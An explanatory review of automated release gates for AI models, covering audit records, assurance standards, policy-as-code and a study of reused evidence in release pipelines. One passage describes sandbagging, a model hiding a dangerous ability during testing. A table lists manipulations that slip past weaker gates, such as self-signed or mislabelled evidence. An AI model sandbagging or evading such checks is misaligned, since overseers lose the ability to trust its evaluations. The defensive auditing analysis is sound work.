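# Automated release gates for AI systems and the records they leave for auditors

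## Release gates, their records and the auditor's question

A release gate is a checkpoint between testing an AI model and using it. It compares test results with rules written beforehand and returns one of three outcomes: release the model, hold it back, or refer the decision to people. Software teams used such checkpoints, usually called quality gates, before language models existed. Conventional programs are fairly easy to check because the same input should always produce the same output, so a test either passes or fails. A language model can answer a question well once and badly the next time, so a gate for such a model has to assess what proportion of the answers were good enough.

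Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a release gate for a company's conversational marketing assistant. When a developer merges a change into the main codebase, the pipeline builds the new version and runs a set of test questions on it (59 at the start of the study, 133 by the end). It then computes five figures, including the share of safety tests passed and the share of researched answers that cite a source. If all five reach their thresholds, the gate returns "promote". If any falls below 70% of its threshold, the gate returns "rollback". Otherwise, it refers the version to the engineers. In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate rejected two versions outright.

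In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) map the software that produces and runs AI systems. They list evaluation as a training step, but put prompts, safety filters and the compression that makes a model cheaper to run in a later layer, with the software that serves users. A developer can therefore test a bare model and then ship something that behaves differently. So the candidate, which is what a gate judges, has to be defined as the exact model together with its data, code, configuration and intended use.

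A risk criterion states how much of which risk is acceptable. In an invented example, the developer of a chatbot that answers the public's health questions has written down one criterion, at most 10 seriously wrong answers per 100,000 conversations. This criterion concerns conversations with real users, and a new version has not had any yet, so the gate uses the results of controls, which are required checks such as a safety evaluation. For each control, it applies a threshold, the measured value at which the gate's decision changes.

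### Who makes the decision

In an ordinary machine-learning pipeline, a program can make the final release decision. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which concerns a small language model trained on problems it creates itself, describes a gate that releases a candidate only if it passes all four checks, with any unmeasured check counted as failed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of model training, says developers should write down the thresholds before the training run, because anyone who picks them after seeing the results can pick ones that the model happens to meet. A program then evaluates the thresholds and promotes the model if it meets them all. This is convenient for an auditor, who can recompute the decision from the rules and the inputs.

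Many gates called "automated" stop short of this. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) tests the same platform as Maiorano with three layers of evaluation, only one of which operates as the automated gate. The other two produce reports for people, who then decide. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses on systems that answer questions from a client's documents. Its four outcomes are promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable", the last for cases without any usable result. Missing evidence can never lead to promotion. The firm's consultants review whatever the gate did not promote, which is a sensible use of their time, but a case the gate promotes by mistake gets no such review.

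At frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, people make the final release decision, informed by automated test results. The criterion is often a description of a dangerous capability rather than a rate, and an auditor cannot check the decision by recomputing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of these companies, recommends that auditors read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff to learn how far practice follows policy. The interviews matter because safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule, and a completed checklist does not show whether that happened. The records of a human decision therefore need to include, as well as the outcome, the names of those who decided, the evidence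 they had and their reasons for setting any of it aside.

### The release log and the operating log

Every control should leave an evidence record, which contains the result and details of what was tested, by whom, when and under which rules. The gate adds a decision record, which contains its output (release, hold or refer) and the reasons. A waiver is the recorded permission to release a model even though a control failed or nobody ran it. The release log contains all of these records and the approvals in chronological order, so that someone can later find out why the developer released the model.

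Existing designs suggest what a release record could contain. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, each release has a manifest that records the parent version, the datasets, the training settings and the full gate report, and the system blocks any attempt to write the same release twice. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes an "audit package" with the policy version applied, a description of the deployment, the test results, the scores and the decision.

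An operating log, by contrast, records what the system did once it was running. Cesarano and Monperrus list typical contents: users' requests, the model's outputs, the documents it retrieved, the tools it called, delays and errors. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act concerns this sort of log. As quoted in Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), it requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. A log can satisfy that wording without recording why the developer thought the system fit for release.

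People confuse the two logs partly because the vocabulary overlaps. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for keeping evidence about decisions in running systems, describes software that may release an output, block it or defer it to a human. Nearly the same verbs describe a release gate, but a release gate decides once about a whole candidate, while the software in *AIREP* decides about one output at a time when the system is in use.

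The health chatbot's operating log could show that it gave a user dangerous advice on a particular day, but not whether the developer had measured the rate of such errors before release, or what rate it found. The release log would contain that rate, but no conversations with users of the new version.

An auditor often needs both the release record and the deployment record, and a link between them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers link the approved model version to a specific deployment and record the time, the place, the decision to go live and any limits on who may use it. Without that link, the auditor may be reading a faultless release log for a version that is not in use.

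### What an auditor does

In everyday speech an audit is any close inspection, but the accounting profession uses the word more strictly. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for the profession, and its staff explain in *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that "audit" ordinarily refers to financial statements. In assurance, the wider activity, a practitioner gathers evidence about someone's statement and reports a conclusion so that other people can place more confidence in the statement. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information and sustainability, and it would cover a claim about a release gate. Writers on AI still use the word "auditor" for this wider work, and by an external auditor they mean a party outside the developer that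 tests a stated claim against evidence and reports a conclusion.

Usually the developer measures the system and the auditor checks what the developer says about the results. The IAASB calls this an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the auditor questions the chatbot and counts the bad answers itself, which requires much less from the developer's records and much more from the auditor.

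Before accepting the work, the practitioner must establish that certain conditions hold, two of which matter most here. The first is that the criteria, meaning the benchmarks for measuring the subject, are suitable: relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners applying them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. The standard rules out vague descriptions of expectations. A limit of 10 in 100,000 is much better than a vague expectation, but it is only as reliable as the accompanying definition of "seriously wrong". The second condition is that the practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence needed for the conclusion. This condition fails if the developer will not hand over the records or never kept them.

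Zhao applies these conditions to claims about AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. A claim is auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" doesn't specify these, so it isn't auditable, whatever the logs contain. An auditable claim can be supported, contradicted or undecidable, and a lost record can make it undecidable. Zhao adds that these verdicts are not assurance opinions, because the scheme doesn't cover matters such as sampling and the auditor's independence.

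For a release gate, the definition separates two claims that developers could easily confuse. The first is that every version released between January and June passed all required controls under version 3 of the gate's rules. The second is that the released chatbot gives at most 10 seriously wrong answers per 100,000 conversations. Good records could be almost enough to settle the first claim. They are only indirect evidence for the second, which is about how the model behaves in use, and that evidence is only as good as the tests behind it.

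### Limited and reasonable assurance

The practitioner's conclusion gives one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance means that the practitioner has reduced the risk of wrongly clearing a materially false statement to an acceptably low level. The IAASB staff describe this assurance as high but not absolute. The practitioner expresses the conclusion as a positive opinion, and the standard gives the example "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law".

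Limited assurance leaves a larger risk of error, though the practitioner must still do enough work for the result to be meaningful to readers. The practitioner reports only that the work turned up no reason to think the entity had broken the rules. How much readers should rely on that conclusion depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked, so under the IAASB standard a limited assurance report should describe the work in more detail.

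The two levels also require different work. *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, notes that a practitioner giving limited assurance may examine fewer items or carry out fewer procedures. For reasonable assurance, the international standard requires the practitioner to understand the internal controls over how the entity prepared its information, and to do more than ask the staff in charge when checking whether those controls exist in practice. A practitioner who means to rely on the controls must also test their operation. An auditor giving limited assurance about a gate might read the decision records for a few releases and follow up anything odd. Reasonable assurance would probably also require evidence that the gate worked as designed throughout the period and that nobody could bypass it to release a model.

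Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-level scale for frontier laboratories and also call its lowest level "limited assurance", so the two uses of the term are easy to confuse. Their levels depend on how much access the auditor has and how much the auditor must trust the company. They say that audits at the lower two levels can catch honest errors but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

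### Accepting a record

Under the IAASB standard, a practitioner may take documents as genuine unless there is reason to believe otherwise, but must still consider whether the information in them is reliable. Accepting a record means relying on it as evidence for a stated claim at a stated level of assurance, so the same record can be acceptable for one purpose and useless for another. For example, a decision record may be enough to support, with limited assurance, the claim that the gate returned "release" on 3 March, but it is nowhere near enough to support, with reasonable assurance, the claim that the chatbot meets its risk criterion.

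The developer also writes most of these records and has an interest in what they show. Two cryptographic techniques make later tampering easier to detect.

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An auditor who has the original hash can therefore check whether the file has changed by computing the hash again and comparing the two.

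A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses the key to compute a value from the file, usually from its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the secret key produced the signature and that the file hasn't changed since. The check reliably identifies the signer only if the signer has kept the key secret.

Some claims for these techniques are too strong. Outsiders who recompute the hashes in an audit package still have to trust the vendor, although *AI Deployment Authorisation* says its package makes this unnecessary. A false test result has a hash just as a true one does, and a vendor who stores both the package and the list of hashes can replace them together. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can repeat a training run and get the identical model file, so a matching hash does not show whether the model came from the training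 procedure described in its papers. Both techniques protect the integrity of a log's entries but not the log's completeness, so neither can reveal a failed test that nobody entered.

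## How a written risk criterion becomes an automated decision

The health chatbot's criterion allows at most 10 seriously wrong answers per 100,000 conversations. A program cannot apply this criterion until the developer has chosen what to measure, which questions to ask, how to grade the answers, and what threshold and rule to use. Each choice can change the decision, and the final record may show very few of them.

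The developer first chooses what to measure. "Seriously wrong" might become "advice that would delay urgent treatment", measured as the share of answers that contain it. An average score would be a worse choice because it can hide a few severe failures. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) gives the example of a support chatbot that may launch only if its mean toxicity score on a set of hostile prompts is below 0.05. Suppose 20 answers in 1,000 get the maximum score of 1 and the rest get 0.02. The mean is just under 0.04, so the chatbot passes despite the 20 extremely toxic answers.

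The test set is harder to get right. A chatbot that only just met the health criterion would give one seriously wrong answer in 10,000 conversations, so a test of 1,000 ordinary questions would usually turn up none. Developers therefore favour difficult and hostile questions, which produce enough failures to count. But they can't work out the failure rate in use from the failure rate on these questions unless they know how often real users ask them. The gate that Zeloni and colleagues describe can weight each category of question by its share of real traffic, but by default it weights each category by its share of the test set.

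The answers then need a grader, which may be a person, a fixed check (such as whether the answer cites a source) or a second language model, usually called an LLM judge. Two graders may disagree even when they follow the same written instructions. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed research on putting responsible-AI principles into practice in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, and two of them applied the same written criteria to decide which of 455 papers to include. Their initial agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the conflicts by discussion, which a gate running on every code change cannot do.

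### Rules in code

Once the developer has chosen a threshold, they can write the rule as a program. *Policy as code* means writing policies in a form that a computer can enforce and that developers can test and keep under version control (*A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*, 2025). One common tool, Open Policy Agent, evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. In a machine-learning pipeline, such rules can block an update that misses a safety threshold or has no verifiable origin. Auditors can use the version history to see what the rule was on the day of the decision.

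A policy engine only compares the values it receives. It can check that a safety score of 0.97 exceeds a threshold of 0.95, but not whether the safety tests were any good. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) adds that these engines work on the state of a system and not on linked evidence, so their data model does not cover claims about where a result came from. A rule can easily require a test report to exist, but it is harder to show that the report is about this candidate and not an earlier version.

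The code can also differ from the policy it is supposed to implement. Catapang describes a fairness rule that flags a chatbot if the rates at which it recommends refunds to two groups differ by more than 0.1. In the worked example, the rates are 65% and 55%. The difference is exactly 0.1, so the rule would not flag the result, although Catapang says it would. To recompute a decision, an auditor therefore needs both the policy document and the code that ran.

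### The fields of a decision record

Catapang's design places three gates at each stage of a model's life: one for measured performance and safety, one for legal and procedural requirements, and one for carbon and water use. Each stage has an interface that receives test results and returns a signed decision. The table lists its fields.

| Part | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Metrics | The name and value of each measurement |
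| Request | Metadata | Code version, model identifier, time, and who or what made the request |
| Response | Decision | Pass, block or throttle |
| Response | Reasons | For each reason: the metric, its value, the threshold and the rule's identifier |
| Response | Artefacts | For each evidence file: its location, its hash and the signer's identifier |
| Response | Audit identifier | A unique number for this decision |

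The "reasons" field is the most useful to an auditor. It gives the value, the threshold and the name of the rule, so anyone who has the rule can repeat the comparison. The gate also writes a short manifest that lists the stage, the type of gate, the result and the evidence for each check.

The interface has no separate fields for the number of test questions, the version of the test set or the identity of the grader, all of which an auditor would want. From the score alone, an auditor can't tell whether 97% comes from 33 questions or 33,000. The evidence files may include these details, but the interface doesn't require them. It also has no "refer to people" outcome or field for a person's approval, although in Catapang's own examples a safety lead or a reviewer signs off after a block.

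Catapang also warns that an organisation can set thresholds so lenient that the gate rarely blocks anything, and proposes documenting the reasons for each threshold and having it independently reviewed. The gate's record would be better if it linked to those reasons. Catapang's proposal is a design with a test plan but no results yet. Maiorano reports results from a working gate.

### A gate with thresholds from its own past

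The marketing assistant's gate uses five measures. Maiorano gives a reason for each threshold.

| Measure | How the gate computes it | Threshold | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tests with no detected issue, as a share of all tests | At least 80% | Earlier versions scored about 92–95% |
| Context preservation | Research tests with a conversation history in which the assistant kept the context | At least 90% | The software should keep context every time, so a loss suggests a design fault |
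| Response time | The time within which 95% of answers arrive | Under 15 seconds | Internal users gave up on slower answers |
| Safety | Safety tests passed, as a share of all safety tests | At least 95% | "Near-zero tolerance", with room for borderline questions |
| Evidence coverage | Answers that cite a source, as a share of those that need research | At least 80% | Earlier versions scored 88–95%, and users expect sources for four claims in five |

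None of these thresholds is based on a level of harm. Those for task success and evidence coverage are slightly below what the system had already achieved, so they can detect a version much worse than its predecessors, but not whether the predecessors were good enough. The safety threshold has no such baseline, and "near-zero tolerance" is hard to reconcile with letting one safety test in 20 fail. The rollback line is looser still, at 70% of the threshold, or 66.5%, so if a version failed three safety tests in ten, the gate would hold it for the engineers to review but wouldn't reject it outright.

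Maiorano suggests raising the safety threshold to at least 99% for healthcare. The test questions don't resemble real conversations, so it is unknown how that threshold relates to the health chatbot's limit. If they did, a 99% threshold would permit 1,000 failures per 100,000 conversations, a hundred times the chatbot's limit.

In the study, the gate rolled back only runs 1 and 2. Both had evidence coverage of 50%, below the 56% rollback line, but they passed on every other measure. Run 3 used the same number of questions and scored 100%. The gate promoted that version and every later one, including three with evidence coverage of 86% or 90%. It never returned "hold", so the study has no example of the engineers deciding a borderline case.

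Maiorano tested how much each measure mattered by removing it and recomputing the decisions. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted both rejected versions, because evidence coverage was the only measure they failed. The result therefore doesn't independently confirm that those versions were dangerous or that the promoted ones were sound.

Removing the safety measure had even less effect, changing no decisions. The published results suggest this was because the safety score changed only when the question set did: it was 97% in all nine runs with 59 questions, 98% in all four with 88, and 96% in all eight with 106. Every version may have been equally safe, but it seems at least as likely that the versions failed the same few questions each time and that the tests were not sensitive enough to detect differences between them.

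Maiorano also compared the automated checks with human judgement. Two people who had not seen the automated verdicts rated 60 answers, 20 that had failed the checks and 40 that had passed. The first agreed with the checks on 67% of the answers (kappa 0.17), and the second on 63% (kappa 0.00, no better than chance).

Part of the disagreement is harmless, because 16 of the 20 failures were for slow answers and the text of an answer doesn't show how long it took. The passes are more worrying, because an LLM judge that rated the same answers rejected 9 of the 40 that had passed, for faults such as cut-off text and invented product features. If the judge was right, the gate passed some answers that contained fabrications. Maiorano reasonably calls the two kinds of check complementary, but the gate used only one of them.

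The published pseudocode also treats all five measures, including response time, as if higher were better. Run as written, it would reject a version that answered in 8 seconds, because 8 is less than 70% of 15, and accept one that took 20. It would not have promoted any of the 38 runs, because all took less than 15 seconds. Maiorano reports 36 promotions, so the program in use must have been different. The mistake was probably made in preparing the paper, but an auditor who had only the pseudocode would have failed to reproduce the decisions.

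### A gate that checks its grader

Zeloni and colleagues are more careful with the grader in the consulting firm's gate for document-based systems. An LLM judge scores answers, but its scores can't block a release until the firm has tested the judge against human labels for that client's subject. Until then, a poor score can only send a case to a consultant.

For a serious validation, two people independently label at least 100 cases. The cases must include borderline ones, and good and bad answers must each make up at least 30%. The firm then measures how well the judge's scores match the labels and how uncertain that estimate is. The result applies only to the exact model, instructions and threshold tested, so the firm has to validate the judge again if the supplier changes the model.

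Zeloni and colleagues' own experiment shows why this is worth doing. They took 1,200 answers from a public benchmark and asked two older OpenAI models which answers the source documents supported. They scored each judge by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen supported answer above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing would score 0.5. The cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 0.60, and GPT-4o scored 0.78. The cheaper model's output showed no sign of its poor accuracy, since every response was correctly formatted and included a plausible explanation. GPT-4o's accuracy also varied, from 0.88 on one set of questions to 0.62 on legal contracts. The benchmark's labels came from language models calibrated against people and may contain errors, but the gap between the two judges is large.

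Each check in the gate is set to observe, review or block. Some failures, such as leaking personal data, block a release even if someone has set the check to "observe" by mistake. One blocked case blocks the whole version. If the judge returns an unusable result, such as a score outside the permitted range, the gate sends the case to a person instead of recording a zero, which would make the judge's error look like a very bad answer.

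A statistical rule then compares the new version with the old one. If 45 of 50 test cases pass, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The gate therefore represents each version's pass rate as a range of possible values with probabilities attached, and computes

ρ = P(p_new < p_old − δ),

the probability that the new version's pass rate is lower than the old one's by more than a margin δ, normally three percentage points. By default, the rule blocks the version if ρ is at least 0.8 and refers it to people if ρ is at least 0.5. A version with a 45% chance of being materially worse would therefore get through this rule. The firm also has a stricter setting that refers versions from 0.4.

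This rule has the same weakness as Maiorano's thresholds because it compares each version with the system's own past performance. If five releases each lost two percentage points, the total loss would be ten points, but no single loss would exceed the margin. The comparison with the previous version might therefore miss the decline, though the checks on individual answers might catch it.

### Legal requirements as code

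Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, use a formula that deals with gradual decline:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ).

The candidate may score below the baseline by up to a set margin, but never below a fixed floor. With a floor of 85%, a baseline of 92% and a margin of 3 points, the threshold is 89%. If the baseline drops to 87%, subtracting the margin gives 84%, so the floor applies and the threshold is 85%. Someone still has to choose the floor, and that choice could be arbitrary. Paul and Nandy's system at least stores each number with its source, so an auditor can question it.

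The formula is part of a larger attempt to turn the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8–15) into code. Paul and Nandy wrote 43 criteria in Rego, in six modules covering data lineage, output monitoring, human oversight, robustness testing, a risk registry and audit logging. Each run produces evidence indexed by article.

The Act often uses terms that a program can't compute, such as "possible biases". Paul and Nandy replace this phrase with eight measurable proxies, which they test by changing the demographic details in a prompt and comparing the answers. A program can then check whether each difference is too large, but it can't determine whether the eight proxies cover the biases that the law is about. Paul and Nandy made that legal judgement when they wrote the rules. They acknowledge this, and say that vague standards must be turned into explicit, recorded numbers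 before any check can verify them.

Human oversight is difficult for a different reason. A rule can check that a named person approved the release, but it is much harder to check that the person read the evidence and was free to refuse.

Paul and Nandy tried the system on an advisory chatbot with 12,000 queries a day and on a content generator. It found all 12 problems that a manual expert audit had found, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. The abstract of *Governance-as-Code* instead reports that existing documentation tools, such as model cards, missed the 12 problems. Model cards describe a model and don't test anything, so the manual audit is the better benchmark. But matching the audit's findings doesn't show how many problems both methods missed, or how often the rules raise false alarms.

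*Audit-as-Code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026) describes a framework that links versioned rules to evidence about the data, the model and its performance. The framework then calculates a readiness score that combines governance risk with qualities such as traceability and explainability. Depending on the system's risk tier, the outcome is to proceed, fix the problems or stop. One set of evidence can serve several regulations, which would save a lot of duplicated work. The single score is questionable, though. If good traceability can offset a poor safety result, the total could hide the safety failure, so an auditor needs the component scores.

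Other projects focus on the evidence. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) adds 16 properties for AI to OSCAL, a standard format for cybersecurity compliance information. Its software generates the evidence while the model trains, so nobody has to write it up afterwards. The project tried this on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system. Such trials are still small. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found many designs and prototypes but few evaluations in realistic production settings.

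### The wording of frontier frameworks

Frontier laboratories set out their risk criteria in published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The framework wording it quotes is far from anything a policy engine could apply. The Anthropic text in the table comes from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

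| Company | Wording | What a program would still need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm includes "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" | The acceptable probability of that harm, and a way to estimate it from tests |
| OpenAI | A "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up "for several months" | A measure of one generation's improvement, and a number of months |
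| Anthropic | Attackers are "highly unlikely" to obtain information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophe | A probability, a baseline and the size of the increase |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels correspond to "heightened risk of severe harm" | Definitions of "heightened" and "severe" |

OpenAI's self-improvement threshold comes closest to a coded rule because it contains a ratio and a reference year. More often, the frameworks use terms such as "meaningful uplift", meaning that a model gives real help to someone trying to cause harm. Suppose a trial found that novices with access to the model completed 30% more steps of a dangerous procedure than novices without it. A program could compute the 30%, but it couldn't determine whether 30% was meaningful unless people had decided that beforehand. The answer might also depend on which steps the model helped novices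 complete.

Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated its acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. The criterion for the invented health chatbot comes closer, but its developer has a much easier task because wrong answers can be counted. No company scored above 10% for measurable safeguard thresholds. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1% on successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

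Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company would score well for a detailed document even if it ignored it, and badly for a thin public document even if its private procedures were careful. The scoring also relies on judgement, giving 25% for a criterion that a framework "partially" addresses and 50% for one it "moderately" addresses, which is the kind of language the study criticises in the frameworks. Several researchers reviewed the scores and published their reasons, so readers can at least check them. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, discloses that it helped write the framework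 of G42, which came third.

### Firm numbers or judgement

Stelling and colleagues give two arguments for explicit risk limits. A company that doesn't state how much risk it accepts still accepts some amount through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine that amount. Explicit limits also make it obvious when a company relaxes them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. The company's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could notice this only because the draft contained numbers instead of relying on phrases like "meaningful uplift".

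There is also a serious case for keeping human judgement in the decision. Aviation could set its limits by learning from accidents, but some of the harms at issue here could be irreversible, and many of the capabilities are new, so a precise threshold might be wrong. A model may also hide a dangerous ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. A program that checks only the score would release that model, but an experienced evaluator might notice that its answers looked oddly weak. A fixed threshold also gives a developer under commercial pressure a score to aim just below.

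These arguments are good reasons not to let a number authorise a release by itself, but much weaker reasons to have no numbers at all. A threshold can be set up so that crossing it stops the release until named people have decided what to do, while staying below it doesn't oblige anyone to release the model. The evaluator who suspects sandbagging can still object, and an auditor can check whether each crossing led to a recorded decision. Stelling and colleagues favour a stricter version, in which crossing a capability threshold requires safeguards of a stated strength, and the company pauses if it can't provide them.

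Many of the frameworks in the study leave room for discretion, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. OpenAI's and Anthropic's also allowed the company to take its competitors' practices into account. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that the study scored, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released similar capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. To check a decision made under such a clause, an auditor would need evidence about the competitor's model and safeguards, which the developer's own release log is unlikely to contain.

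## How a gate checks that its evidence belongs to the release

Rerunning every control after every change is slow, expensive and often unnecessary. If the developers of the health chatbot correct a spelling mistake in the user manual, they don't need to repeat the medical safety test. Teams therefore keep earlier evidence records and let the gate read them again. But a stored pass may come from a test that used last month's model, an older dataset, a version meant for doctors, or rules that the company has since replaced, and the gate can't detect these differences from the score alone.

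*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) defines when a gate may accept an old record and measures how often reuse goes wrong in public pipelines. In its design, one program, the planner, chooses which controls to run again after a change. A second program, the gate, then uses all the evidence, new and old, to decide whether to release the candidate.

### Six conditions for a valid record

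A written policy P gives each control k a contract that lists the inputs D(k) the control depends on, the keys S(k) that may sign its results, and the longest time τ(k) a result stays usable. An evidence record q is valid for a candidate a at time t if it meets all six conditions in the table. Here v_a(d) is the hash of the candidate's own copy of input d, and χ_a is the candidate's deployment context, meaning its intended use, setting and risk tier.

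| Condition | In symbols | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| An authorised party signed the record | q's signature verifies under a key in S(k) | A model team certifying its own work |
| The control's contract is the current one | contract hash in q = hash of k's contract in P | A result produced under an old contract |
| The deployment is the same | context hash in q = hash of χ_a | A result from a different deployment |
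| The inputs are the same | inputs listed in q = D(k), and hash of d in q = v_a(d) for every d in D(k) | A result for an earlier model or dataset |
| The result is recent enough | t ≤ time of test + τ(k) | Expired evidence |
| The control passed | status of q = pass | A failed test |

The contract doesn't include the pass threshold. Suppose the developer raises the threshold for a safety test from 95% to 99%. An old record of a pass at 96% would still meet all six conditions unless the policy listed the threshold among the control's inputs, so an auditor should check that the policy lists it.

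The gate releases a candidate only if the candidate specifies the current policy and every mandatory control has a valid record. The list of mandatory controls depends on the risk tier, so a team could be tempted to declare a low tier. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla therefore make the risk classification a mandatory control too, with its own signed record tied to the deployment context. Their gate returns only "release" or "hold", so a company that allows waivers would have to handle them outside these rules and record them separately.

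The gate works out which records are mandatory without using the planner's output. Software pipelines often promote a version once every scheduled job has succeeded, which can happen even if a bug made the planner skip the fairness test after the dataset changed. In that case, the gate looks for a fairness record with the new dataset's hash, finds only the record for the old dataset and holds the release. A faulty planner can therefore waste computing time or delay a release, but it can't get a candidate through without the required records. Auditors can focus on the gate and the policy, and worry much less about the planner.

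Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also show when reusing records leads to the same decision as running everything again. The main requirement is that D(k) includes every input that could change the control's result, or D\*(k) ⊆ D(k), where D\*(k) is the set of those inputs. The developer must also identify each input by its hash or by a stated test of equivalence, and the control must give the same result whenever its inputs are the same.

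Tests of language models often fail that last requirement because the answers vary from run to run. The proof allows statistical tests as long as both approaches use the same decision rule, but this condition seems too weak. A chatbot that scored 96% on a test with a 95% threshold might score 94% on a second run with identical inputs, so reusing the first result would preserve a pass that was due to chance.

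### Nine manipulations and three gates

To test the design, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla wrote a policy with nine controls and three risk tiers. They started each trial with a release whose evidence was complete and valid, changed something, and then introduced one fault or manipulation. They compared their full gate with two simpler ones. The planner-trusting gate releases a candidate when every control the planner scheduled has passed. The signature-only gate requires the name of the current policy and a signed pass for each mandatory control, but doesn't check who signed or which model, data and deployment the record describes.

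| Fault or manipulation | Planner-trusting gate | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips the fairness test after the dataset changes | Release | Release | Hold |
| A team presents evidence from another deployment | Release | Release | Hold |
| Someone edits a failed privacy result into a pass after signing | Release | Hold | Hold |
| The model team signs its own robustness result | Release | Release | Hold |
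| The evidence has expired | Hold | Release | Hold |
| The policy changes just before release | Release | Hold | Hold |
| A team submits a tier-3 system as tier 1 | Release | Release | Hold |
| Nobody runs a mandatory control | Release | Hold | Hold |
| An input missing from the policy's list changes | Release | Release | Release |
| **Held** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

All three gates also released two legitimate candidates and held one that had genuinely failed a control. The planner-trusting gate's single success was partly luck, because the planner found the expired record and reran the control, and the new run happened to fail.

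Mukhopadhyay and Nalla designed both the gate and the manipulations, and most of the manipulations break a rule that the gate was built to enforce, so the eight-out-of-nine result doesn't estimate how much real misconduct the gate would catch. The signature-only gate's poor result is more informative, because a genuine record about the wrong model still has a valid signature and passes that gate. The extra checks are also fast. On a laptop, the full gate usually took less than half a millisecond for nine controls and about 45 milliseconds for 1,000.

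The design assumes that nobody has stolen a signing key or altered the gate's code, and that authorised testers report what they measured. If a safety team signed a false pass with its own key, all three gates would accept the pass.

### A dependency that nobody declared

In the manipulation that defeated every gate, someone changed the definition of the groups that the fairness test compares. The policy didn't list this definition among the test's inputs, so every listed input still had the right hash and the record met all six conditions, even though the stored result described the old groups. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, because nobody had forged anything. The health chatbot's developer could make the same mistake by listing the model and the test questions as inputs but not the instructions given to the LLM judge.

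Mukhopadhyay and Nalla looked for this mistake in 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for machine-learning pipelines. A DVC project has a file that lists its stages, such as data preparation, training and evaluation, and each stage's inputs and settings. DVC reruns a stage only if something listed for it has changed, or if it uses the output of a stage that must run again. They treated each stage as a control and its output as the evidence.

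For each of the 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes) in the projects' histories, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla worked out which stages DVC's rule would rerun. They compared this with an analysis of the code that started from the script a stage runs, then traced the code files that script imports and the files those import in turn. The analysis also included configuration files named in the code, and ignored changes to comments and formatting.

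DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage executions, but in 3.3% of commits it reused at least one stale result, meaning one whose underlying code or settings had changed. This happened at least once in 218 pipelines (31%). The 3.3% average includes many harmless commits, such as the 18% that changed only documentation. Among commits that changed code, the rate was 8.9%, which is probably a better guide to the risk when a developer updates a model.

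The lists of inputs were often incomplete. In the latest versions of the projects, 54% of stages that ran a Python script left out at least one local code file they used, and 6% left out the script itself. Most of these omissions were usually harmless because the missing file rarely changed unless a listed file changed too, which may be why nobody noticed them.

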